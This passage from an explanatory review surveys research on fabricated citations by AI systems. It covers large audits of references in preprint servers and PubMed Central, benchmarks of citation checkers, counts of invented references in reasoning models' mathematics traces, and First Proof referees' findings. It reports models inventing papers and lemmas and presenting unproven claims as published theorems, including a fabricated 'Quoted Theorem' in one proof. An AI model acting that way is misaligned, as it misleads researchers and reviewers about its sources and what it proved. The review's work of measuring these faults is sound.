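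The program is cautious about declaring a match, which is sensible for a library but makes it a poor detector of fabricated sources. Anyone who reads "no match" as "fabricated" will wrongly accuse someone of inventing a source each time the program misses a real one. The program's accuracy also depends on the references. Informedness stayed above 0.8 at nearly every threshold on 198,355 items from zbMATH Open's own articles, but it was lower on 2,963 items from an online handbook of mathematical functions.

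### Fabricated works that a search does find

The formula assumes that a search never finds a fabricated work, but some searches appear to find one. GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of its fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. A checker who only confirmed that each link opened a journal page would have accepted all 21.

Let f be the chance that a search wrongly confirms a fabricated source. The probability that an unlocatable source is fabricated then becomes

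p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

With p = 0.20, r = 0.95 and f = 0.10, 82% of the sources that cannot be found are fabricated, slightly below the earlier 83%. The change in f has a larger effect on the sources that the search finds. They are all real when f is zero, but when f is 0.10, the 780 sources found among 1,000 citations include 20 fabricated ones, or 2.6%.

This error is probably becoming more common. Yin's team found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear as references in other papers. The number has risen steeply since 2024. Peer review removes few such references. When the team compared 2,241 biology preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions, 85.3% of those references were still there. So finding a title in the bibliography of a refereed paper is only weak evidence that the work exists. The instructions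 for *CiteAudit*'s checking software account for this by requiring it to reject a citation if the only evidence for it is another paper's bibliography.

### The audit of 111 million references

Yin's audit measures how the share of unmatched references changed after large language models came into wide use. It avoids the weakness of individual searches because it doesn't label individual references as fake. The data come from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

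The team extracted the title from each reference and searched for similar titles in two large open catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, such as web pages, which left 2.33% unmatched. The team extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references.

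In the last step, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some real works still had no match, because of formatting problems or because the main catalogues don't list them. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and rose sharply in 2023. The team used the earlier level as an estimate of the normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

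Here p is the share of references from 2023 onward that are fabricated, and r is the share of real works that the search finds. If almost no sources were fabricated before 2023, the unmatched share in those years was about 1 − r. Later it was p + (1 − p)(1 − r). Subtracting the earlier share from the later one leaves about p × r, which is nearly p when the search finds almost every real work. The team could therefore estimate how many references were fabricated without knowing which ones.

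The method assumes that r stays the same. If authors had started to cite more works that the catalogues lack, the excess would include those too. Yin's team tested the estimate in several ways and got consistent results. They also found higher rates in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.441. That correlation would be unlikely if changes in citing habits explained the whole rise.

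By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That came to about 12,700 references in one month, more than 8,000 of them in PubMed Central. The total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes the trends continued to the end of the year.

The team calls this total conservative, mainly because the test checks only titles and allows for variations in spelling and formatting. A real title with invented authors passes, and so does an invented title that several papers have already copied. The four collections also hold only a fraction of the scientific literature. But a reference goes unmatched if a model badly rewords a real paper's title, so some of the total may be real papers cited under the wrong title.

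The estimate is less reliable for mathematics. The team says its pipeline may make mistakes on niche venues and heavily mathematical documents, and the pipeline has limited coverage of fields whose reference lists omit titles. It could easily fail on a citation to a lemma in an obscure conference volume.

### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues also audited PubMed Central, but they labeled individual references. They published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that their system looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the citation. After applying several filters to remove false alarms, the system searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated if none of them listed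 it, and as an ordinary reference error if the work turned up under a different identifier. The team also used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The system found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. They appeared in 2,810 papers, most of which (2,564) had only one or two. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on a surgical technique, the team checked 30 references and found that 18 were fabricated. Each of the 18 was tailored to the paper's topic and credited to real urologists.

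Topaz's numbers are hard to reconcile with Yin's. Yin's team estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years.

The most likely reason is that Topaz's team left out the references where fabrications are most common. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total. The identifier is the number of a record in PubMed, and a paper that doesn't exist has no record. A fabricated reference can have an identifier only if the number belongs to another work or is itself invented, so many probably have none.

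The same restriction helps explain why the labels are so reliable. CIDRAP reports that the system's precision, the share of flagged references that are fabricated, is 91%. If that holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are real works. The system would then have wrongly flagged only about one reference in 270,000. That low error rate is how it could reach 91% precision even though fabrications were extremely rare. A title and a year in a reasoning trace give a checker much less information.

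Another limitation, according to Practical Neurology, is that the team estimated the system's precision but not its recall, the share of all fabricated references that it caught. The 4,046 are therefore good evidence that the problem exists and is growing, but they don't show how large it is.

Journalists at *Nature* ran a smaller test with more checking by hand, described in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). The company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from all subjects, published in 2025, and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications. For each suspicious citation, they tried the link, then searched the web, then went through the cited journal's archives.

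They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the publications. In 22, the suspicious references turned out to be genuine. Even after a determined search by hand, they could not settle the other 13, some of which cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English. So even among the most suspicious publications in the sample, at least a fifth were false alarms. A mathematician who looks for papers in Soviet conference volumes can expect more unresolved cases like those 13.

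### What a detector's score means when fakes are rare

*CiteAudit* tests software that makes these decisions automatically. Its benchmark has 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, in two parts. The first contains 2,889 real and 467 fake citations collected from actual manuscripts and scholarly records. For the second, the researchers took clean bibliographic entries, left 3,586 unchanged and altered others to produce 2,500 fakes.

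Of these 2,500 fakes, 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors and 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier. A title error can be one substituted keyword, a paraphrase or a new title on the same subject. Author errors include added names, missing names and entirely invented lists. The researchers changed only one kind of detail in each fake, so at least 1,500 keep the title of a real paper and are misremembered rather than fabricated.

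At least two researchers reviewed each label, and the team dropped any citation it could not agree on. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than checking citations in practice, because it removes cases like the 13 that *Nature* could not settle.

The next table shows how five detectors performed on citations from actual manuscripts. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Fakes make up 13.9% of this set, and the last two columns show what the precision would be at other shares of fakes, assuming each detector keeps the same error rates.

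| Detector | Fakes caught | Real citations flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 20% fakes | Precision at 0.5% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 95.1% | 5.2% | 74.9% | 82% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% | 46.0% | 57% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% | 31.6% | 42% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 29% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 19.9% | 28% | 0.8% |

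*CiteAudit*'s system is clearly the best of the five. It searches the web and then scholarly databases, and it accepts an academic work only if the title matches word for word. If an editor ran it on 10,000 references of which 50 were fake, it would catch about 48 of the fakes but also flag about 513 real references, so only about 8.5% of its warnings would be correct. This is close to the 9% that the formula gives for r = 0.95, the value that applies here because the system fails to confirm about 5% of real works.

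The false alarm rates are uncertain. The researchers argue that their artificial fakes resemble natural ones, because GPTZero caught 72.4% of both, but that comparison did not include real references. False alarm rates on those differ widely between the two parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 clean entries but 1,379 of the 2,889 real citations from manuscripts. Abbreviations and missing details in the manuscripts might explain that difference, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of the clean entries and only 26% of the manuscript citations. The researchers noticed that commercial models did not reliably run a search even when told to, which may account for some of this erratic behaviour.

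GPTZero's 47% false alarm rate in *CiteAudit* is also hard to reconcile with its results at ICLR, a large AI conference. Naddaf and Quill report that the company screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 meeting and flagged 9,000 (1.3%) for checking by hand. At a 47% false alarm rate, it would have flagged more than 300,000. The company may have used a stricter threshold or filtered the results first. If 0.5% of the citations were fake and GPTZero caught 72% of them, about 2,500 of the 9,000 flags (28%) were correct. People could check a list of that length, but most of the citations on it would be real.

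*CiteAudit* also requires every detector to answer real or fake, so a detector must choose one even for a work it can't find. *Source or It Didn't Happen*, a later benchmark, avoids this with its "potential" class. It includes 2,450 artificial citations and 957 from rejected conference submissions. Of those 957, 807 come from 647 papers that ICLR's chairs rejected for fabricated references. In mathematics, "potential" is the right label for most theses, letters and papers "in preparation" that a search doesn't find.

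## How often do reasoning models invent references on unsolved problems?

Son and colleagues found at least one fake reference in 54.0% of the reasoning traces they checked, and labelled 17.6% of all the references in those traces as fake. Eight models wrote the traces while working on research-level mathematics without internet access. An automatic judge with an unknown error rate assigned the labels, and it counted badly misquoted real papers as fake along with invented ones.

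### The eight-model study

The researchers took 90 problems from ResearchMath-14K, a collection of 14,056 problems they had extracted from research papers and lists of open problems. In the collection, 59% of the problems are labeled as open and 8% as solved. The researchers gave the 90 problems to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model wrote one trace per problem, for a total of 720.

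The models form four pairs: one from DeepSeek, one from the Kimi family and two from the Qwen family. Each pair has one model from 2025 and one from 2026. None of the models could search, so they had to either recall references from training or invent them.

GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, first went through each trace block by block and copied out every phrase that looked like an external reference. Its instructions were to include papers, books, web addresses and named authors whose work the trace used as support, and to skip named theorems such as the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Codex, an OpenAI agent with web search, then received each phrase with its surrounding block, searched the web, and answered "true" if the reference was fake and "false" otherwise.

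The first step found 19,864 mentions in 629 of the traces. The second step labelled 3,492 of these mentions fake. They came from 389 traces, an average of about nine each. Most were invented titles or false attributions, such as "J. Winkelmann, On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic". The title sounds plausible partly because the Koras–Russell cubic is a real geometric object.

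Son and colleagues also ran a cruder test on four other sets of problems by counting the traces that contained words such as "paper", "journal" or "arxiv". These words appeared in 66.9% of the ResearchMath-14K traces, about 64% of the traces on two other research-level sets, and 10.0% of those on AIME, a competition for secondary school students. The newer models used such words far more often than their predecessors on research-level problems, but hardly more often on AIME. So how much more the newer models cite seems to depend on how academic the question is. The web check covered only ResearchMath-14K, so it's unclear whether a smaller share of the references is fake on easier problems.

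### Fake share and fakes per trace

The fake share is the number of references judged fake divided by the number of mentions inspected. It is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust one citation. Fakes per trace, the average number of references judged fake in one trace, matters more to someone who has to check a whole trace. The last two rows of the table below are averages calculated from the other eight.

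| Model | Mentions per trace | Fakes per trace | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (older) | 4.9 | 0.5 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (newer) | 57.8 | 11.6 | 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 (older) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 (newer) | 60.0 | 8.3 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B (older) | 6.5 | 1.4 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B (newer) | 36.7 | 7.7 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (older) | 20.3 | 4.5 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (newer) | 32.7 | 4.8 | 14.7% |
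| Older models pooled | 8.4 | 1.6 | 19.3% |
| Newer models pooled | 46.8 | 8.1 | 17.3% |

The newer models produced 5.0 times as many fake references per trace as the older ones. But they also produced 5.6 times as many reference mentions overall, so the pooled share of mentions that were fake fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%.

This looks odd next to the DeepSeek and Kimi rows, where the share roughly doubled or more, but the pooled share gives more weight to models that cite more. The two older Qwen models supplied 80% of the older group's mentions, and more than a fifth of those were fake. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 had much lower shares but cited too rarely to lower the pooled figure much. In the newer group, DeepSeek and Kimi supplied 63% of the mentions. If every model counts equally, the average share rises from 14.8% to 17.4%.

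About two thirds of the increase in fake references comes from the newer models citing more often, and the rest from higher fake shares in the DeepSeek and Kimi pairs. The older models averaged 1.6 fakes per trace and the newer ones 8.1. If each older model had cited as often as its successor but kept its own fake share, the older group would have averaged 6.1.

The share for Kimi K2 is imprecise because the model made only about 170 mentions in all 90 traces. A rounded figure of 0.1 fakes per trace could mean 5 to 13 fakes, which would put the share between 3% and 8%. Even the top of that range is well below its successor's 13.8%.

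In an earlier version of their paper, Son and colleagues concluded that factuality on research-level prompts "is moving backward". They qualify this in the current version, reporting that the number of fake citations per response grew in all four model pairs, but the share of citations that were fake rose in only two, stayed about level in one and fell in the other. In the larger Qwen pair, the number per response grew only from 4.5 to 4.8. A citation from Qwen3.5 397B is less likely to be fake than one from its predecessor, although a full response contains about as many fakes.

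Neither measure accounts for the length of a trace. A model that writes several times as much has more room for references, so the newer models may not cite more references per word than the older ones.

In Naser's audit of ten models, GPT-5-mini had the lowest hallucination rate (11.4%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest (56.8%). The number of citations also varied, with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano writing 3,555 and 3,293, while the other eight models each wrote between 5,393 and 9,117 in response to the same prompts. Ranking the models by their number of fake citations would therefore have favored the two GPT-5 models partly because they cited less.

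### How reliable are the labels?

The instructions for Codex define a fake as a specific reference that is likely "fabricated, nonexistent, or materially mismatched". They don't define "materially mismatched", which could easily cover a real paper with the wrong authors. The 17.6% therefore combines fabricated and misremembered sources in unknown proportions. The distinction could matter a great deal, as it did in Naser's audit.

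*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper by the *Lancet* audit team, tests whether models can supply references for biomedical passages. It distinguishes between inventing a reference, declining to answer, and naming a real paper with wrong details.

Other instructions make Codex, the judge in the mathematics study, undercount fake references. Codex must answer "false", meaning not fake, when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often will be for invented papers in obscure areas of mathematics.

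Codex has only two possible answers and must also answer "false" if the phrase is not a reference at all, so stray phrases get the same label as real papers. Both appear to remain among the 19,864 mentions. If a fifth of the mentions were not references, the fake share among the actual references would be 22%.

Some evidence suggests that the first step collected phrases quite freely. It found references in 629 traces, while the word count found terms like "paper", "book" or "arxiv" in only 482, so at least 147 traces had supposed references without any of those words. Some of these are probably genuine, since a mathematician's name can be enough to identify a source.

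Repetition could inflate the number of fakes. The first step works on one block at a time, and Son and colleagues describe no step that merges duplicates. If the same invented paper appears in six blocks of a trace, the study could count it six times. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of models in longer conversations, found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. The newer models' average of 8.1 fakes per trace may therefore represent considerably fewer than eight invented works.

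Son and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's verdicts on references with human labels, so their paper doesn't show how often the judge is wrong. Four doctoral students in mathematics reviewed a sample of the dataset, but they rated whether the problem statements were clear and complete. The researchers also read 100 traces by hand, but for a different purpose, and those traces came from two models they had used to generate training data.

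The possible error is large enough to matter. Suppose the judge catches a share c of the fakes and wrongly flags a share w of everything else. The true fake share is then

(17.6% − w) / (c − w).

If the judge had the error rates of the best detector in *CiteAudit*, which caught 95.1% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the rest, the true share would be 13.8%. With Gemini 3 Pro's error rates in the same test (75.2% and 14.3%), it would be 5.4%. With a cautious judge that caught 70% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would be 24%. The instruction about ambiguous cases makes the cautious judge more likely than one with Gemini's error rates, but false alarms are common in this kind of work. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, notes that the organizers of ICLR 2026 reported a significant false-positive rate for their automatic checker.

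Fan and colleagues did compare their judge with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on whether the reference was correct for 97.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other for 93.5%. The sample is small, and an agreement rate doesn't separate false alarms from missed fakes. Still, a similar test on the mathematical traces would have considerably narrowed the 5% to 24% range.

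The labels also indicate only whether a source exists. If a trace cites a real paper for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain, Codex should label the reference "false", the same label it gives an accurate citation.

### Does training with search tools explain the increase?

Son and colleagues suggest that the newer models learned to cite while they had a search engine. Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn a reward. In some of this training, the model can search the web and is rewarded for supporting its claims with sources it finds. It may learn that a good answer cites papers and web addresses, and so invent them when a user runs it without search.

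They offer this as a hypothesis, since the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and other parts of their training. Their main evidence is that citing increased in three model families, so the cause is probably not a peculiarity of one training set. But any change that all three developers made between 2025 and 2026 would fit that evidence equally well.

One such change could be more reinforcement learning on reasoning in general. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) studied a related fault called tool hallucination. In one of its tests, the model has no tools and should admit that it can't do a task that requires one. According to a summary in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), reinforcement learning on reasoning made tool hallucination more common even when the training used only school mathematics problems and no tools. If invented references behave like invented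 tools, the newer models could have acquired the fault without any search training.

Longer reasoning could be another cause. Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on legal questions at different levels of reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, the number of different references in its answers rose from 734 to 1,073, while the share of hallucinated claims fell only slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. The model's training was the same throughout, so the increase in references came from longer reasoning.

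An experiment could separate these explanations by training three copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of steps. One copy would have a search tool and earn rewards for citing what it found. Another would have the tool but earn rewards only for correct answers, and the third would train without the tool. The researchers would then give all three copies unsolved problems without search, and count the words, distinct references and invented references in each trace. If the hypothesis is right, the copy rewarded for citing should invent clearly more references than the others. If training on reasoning is enough, the copy that never had a search tool should invent about as many as the copy rewarded for citing.

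*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a tool that zooms in on parts of an image. The researchers trained models for 200 steps with or without the tool, then tested both versions without it and found nearly the same accuracy. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), models that had learned to use tools took a school mathematics test without them and scored within 0.3 percentage points of their original versions.

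These results are about accuracy on tasks with known answers, so they don't count against the hypothesis. A model's accuracy could stay the same even if it had learned to cite papers habitually.

### A prompt that reduced fabricated citations

Son and colleagues cut the share of responses with fabricated citations from 38% to 7% by changing the prompt. Their ordinary prompt tells the model to solve the problem. The new one tells it to act as a bold research mathematician and produce a complete attempt with a definite answer, even if the attempt is wrong.

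The new prompt forbids the model to conclude that the problem is open and includes the instruction "Do NOT survey the literature in place of solving". The model must identify the hardest step and either prove it or label it as an unproven assumption. It may not call an unproven step "well known" or a "standard result", and it must end its response with a line listing what it proved and what it assumed.

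All of this discourages citing, but none of it would help a model remember a title correctly. A simple calculation shows that less citing could account for the whole improvement. If each reference has a chance q of being fake, a response with n references contains at least one fake with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

assuming that the fakes are independent. With q at 17.6%, a 38% chance corresponds to about 2.5 references per response, and a 7% chance to about 0.4. So a model that cited between six and seven times less would produce the same drop without getting any more accurate. If it still gave 2.5 references per response, q would have to fall to about 3%.

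The two percentages aren't enough to tell which of these happened. We would need to know, for each prompt, the number of references per response and the share that were fake. Given the wording of the prompt, the models probably cited far fewer references.

Prompts can also change accuracy while the number of citations stays the same. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), Claude Sonnet gave five citations per response under both the basic prompt and one of the more restrictive ones. The researchers matched 38.1% of the citations from the basic prompt to real works, and 11.9% of those from the restrictive one.

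Even if the new prompt only reduced citing, it helps the reader, because a step labelled as an unproven assumption shows a gap that an invented paper would hide. The mathematics was still poor. The researchers filtered the traces written with the new prompt by length and keyword, drew 1,000 of them, and had two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the approach in each. Both gave verdicts on 994 traces, and they agreed that 628 (63.2%) took an incorrect approach and 25 (2.5%) took a correct one. The judges had no reference solutions, so some of these verdicts may be wrong.

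### Frontier models with and without search

The eight models in the study are open-weight, so they don't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An and colleagues provide the closest evidence for those models on research mathematics. When they ran QED without its citation checks, they found errors in a "high percentage" of the citations by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 in research-level proofs, but they give no figure. The errors include wrong attributions and real papers that don't contain the cited statement, as well as invented sources.

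*HalluHard* reports figures for two frontier models with and without web search. The researchers wrote questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023, half of them rarely cited, and told the models to support their claims with citations. A reference failure means the cited work doesn't exist or its details are wrong. A content failure means the cited work doesn't support the claim.

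| Model | Reference failures without search | Reference failures with search | Content failures without search | Content failures with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the reference failures in both models. It was less effective against content failures, especially for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being unable to open PDF files directly from the links they found.

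*HalluHard*'s failure rates without search are higher than the 17.6% for mathematics, but the two studies are hard to compare. The models in *HalluHard* had to cite something for every claim, while those in the mathematics study chose when to cite. *HalluHard* also counts only claims that come with a reference, so stray phrases don't lower its percentages.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also found that models given real search results still made up between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited.

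Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about real papers with fewer than 50 citations and about papers the researchers had made up. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the paper was made up, and they struggled more with the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that training data usually contains traces of an obscure paper, which makes a model more likely to guess. Proofs on unsolved problems often depend on obscure papers.

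The most recent models do much better in at least one field. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and counted how often they cited a law or section that does not exist. Without search, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of their citations. Across all 33 models, 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations were to laws that don't exist, and the other 3,606 were to nonexistent sections of real laws.

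When the researchers provided a search tool, the rate depended on whether the model used it. All 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. Several small open models rarely or never searched, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited.

Citations to statutes are easier to check than citations to theorems, though. A statute book lists every law and section, so the researchers could tell whether almost any citation was real by looking it up, and they left out the ones they couldn't settle. Mathematics has no such list, so the 0.2% figure is weak evidence of how often the same models would invent a source for a step in a proof.

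## What citation errors do expert referees find in AI-written proofs?

In June 2026, expert referees flagged faulty or missing citations in 23 of 39 AI-written solutions to research problems. The solutions came from a test by First Proof, the project that supplied the questions for Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's citation checker. Of the 23, 15 failed to credit a relevant work and 12 cited a source incorrectly; four did both. Looking up each reference in a catalogue would miss most of these faults, because the cited papers generally exist and the omitted works are not in the reference list.

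### Why unpublished problems help

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research, with solutions they have not yet published. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that AI systems now search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether a model solved a problem or found the solution. When the solution is unpublished, the model cannot find it in the literature, and the organizers still have a correct proof to compare with its answer.

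This also makes some false citations easier to recognize. If a model cites a published theorem that settles the whole problem, it is probably wrong about the theorem, because the contributor is unlikely to have worked out a proof of a result already in print.

Sometimes a model cites a real result that an expert doesn't know. While preparing the June test, the organizers gave the candidate problems to several models, and one model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The problem's author, who presumably had not known of the reference, asked the organizers to drop the problem. So even an expert should look up an unfamiliar citation before calling it invented.

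### The first batch

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organizers published ten questions, invited anyone to try them and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Nobody graded the results formally, but the people who wrote the questions ran ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on them and commented on the output.

Andrew Blumberg's question was in algebraic topology. The best answers stated the right theorem and followed the outline of an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall, but garbled some details. Other runs were much worse. Several cited nonexistent lemmas from Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one invented a paper and credited it with the result. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's surname-matching program would probably have accepted the nonexistent lemmas, because the three authors are real. Blumberg doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't tell from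 his examples how often these errors happen.

In answering Martin Hairer's question in stochastic analysis, ChatGPT quoted a real note from Hairer's homepage but wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. The note has the right result but only a very short sketch of the proof, so readers can't rely on it as a proof. ChatGPT made this error although the prompt included an instruction to follow the standards of scholarship in the mathematical literature. In other attempts, a model started from a false statement about the measure in the question.

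Tamara Kolda asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best answer was correct and needed less computation than her own solution. Kolda searched the web for a few technical words that described the new idea and found it in a 2016 preprint, which the answer had not cited. She notes that the preprint may not be the only source.

### The second batch

The second batch was a formal benchmark. According to Nature, it was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and results.

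Between May 28 and June 1, 2026, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten new problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution: ProofCouncil (from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (from Princeton). ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

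Two or three of the thirty specialist referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it. The organizers asked them to weigh correctness most heavily, but also to comment on citations and attribution. The editors then gave each solution one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two count as passing, and 17 solutions passed.

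The editors also listed the citation problems for each solution. They wrote "missing" if the solution should have cited a relevant work and did not, "incorrect" if a citation was "wrong, non-supporting, or hallucinated", and "both" if it had both problems. Adding up their entries gives these totals:

| System | Solutions | Missing | Incorrect | Both | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
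| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Momus | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 39 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Momus has the fewest flags, but this doesn't show careful scholarship. The editors rejected nine of its ten solutions, and referees have less to correct when a solution has few citations. Momus's answer to Problem 9 had no bibliography, and its only citation was to the wrong paper.

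Eight of the 11 solutions flagged only for missing citations passed, compared with three of the 12 that had an incorrect citation. This is partly a result of the grading rules, which did not allow referees to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" because of its citations. But Abouzaid and colleagues also observed that the systems did best on problems that resembled published ones, and a proof modelled on a published one should cite it. Incorrect citations often occurred at the hardest step of an argument. In at least seven of the nine solutions that had an incorrect citation and did not pass, the citation supported a claim the proof needed.

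The overall share, 23 of 39 solutions (59%), is imprecise because there were only ten problems. All the solutions to Problems 3, 5 and 9 have a flag, and none of those to Problems 4 and 7 do. The same small group of referees also read all the solutions to a given problem, so one referee who cares about citations can add several flags. If the ten problems were a random sample from mathematics, a 95% confidence interval that allows for the variation between them would run from about 31% to 86%.

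The referees may also have missed some faults, since nobody asked them to look up every reference. The editors' list appears to leave out one serious case that the referees noticed, an invented theorem in ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4. The list's 59% is a share of solutions, not of references, so it can't be compared with the 17.6% of references that Son and colleagues found to be fake in reasoning traces.

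### Incorrect citations

The label "incorrect" covers faults of very different severity, as these examples show.

| Solution | What it cited a source for | What the referees found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 9, ChatGPT | A published theorem | The theorem is in the paper, but not at the place given | Minor revisions |
| Problem 2, ChatGPT | A smooth way to embed a paper band in space | The source has a less smooth one, and other authors found the first smooth one | Minor revisions |
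| Problem 8, ProofCouncil | A fact about matroids, which generalize linear independence | One source proves a special case and the other is irrelevant | Reject |
| Problem 5, ChatGPT | A property that holds at every point | The result gives it only at almost every point | Reject |
| Problem 3, UCLA | Two lemmas | Neither seems to be in the cited sources, and one is false | Reject |
| Problem 10, Momus | The definition of a central concept | The definition is wrong, and the source is older than the general concept | Reject |

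Problem 3 shows how an unsupported citation can invalidate a proof. The problem involves non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each weight is independently kept with probability p and otherwise replaced by zero. The question is which values of p guarantee, for every choice of weights, that the total is at least p with probability at least p.

The condition fails for p = 0.4, for example. With three weights of 1/3 each, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of them count, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4.

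Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, suspect that the condition holds for every p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their proof relies on a partial result about the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a statement about sums of real numbers that has been open for almost 40 years. They think proving the whole range may be about as hard as proving that conjecture.

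The UCLA harness claimed much more than they had proved, relying on two lemmas. The first compares the weighted sum with a simpler one, and the second estimates a probability for the simpler sum. The solution presented both as consequences of published work but didn't derive them. The referees could find neither in the cited sources, and they constructed a counterexample to the first. All three referees recommended rejection.

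ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a similar pair of lemmas, also credited to sources that do not contain them. One referee noticed that replacing the strict inequality in its first lemma with a non-strict one would turn the lemma into a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. The rest of the argument appeared correct, so nearly all the difficulty of the problem was in the two lemmas that the model had presented as known. The UCLA harness runs on the same model, so its use of similar lemmas is not independent evidence for them.

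ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem passed because it claimed less. It gave counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved the condition for some particular values, including a family that the referees thought was new. Its citation error was failing to identify its main tool as a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, after a trivial change of scale. With that connection, it could have used the published partial result on the conjecture to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

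ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 contains a more extreme version of the same fault, an invented theorem. The problem, contributed by Larry Guth, is to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem", credited it to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper "Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles", and deduced the inequality from it in one trivial step. The paper is real but contains no such statement, and the theorem is essentially the problem itself. All three referees noticed. Checking only the title and author against a catalogue would have missed the error.

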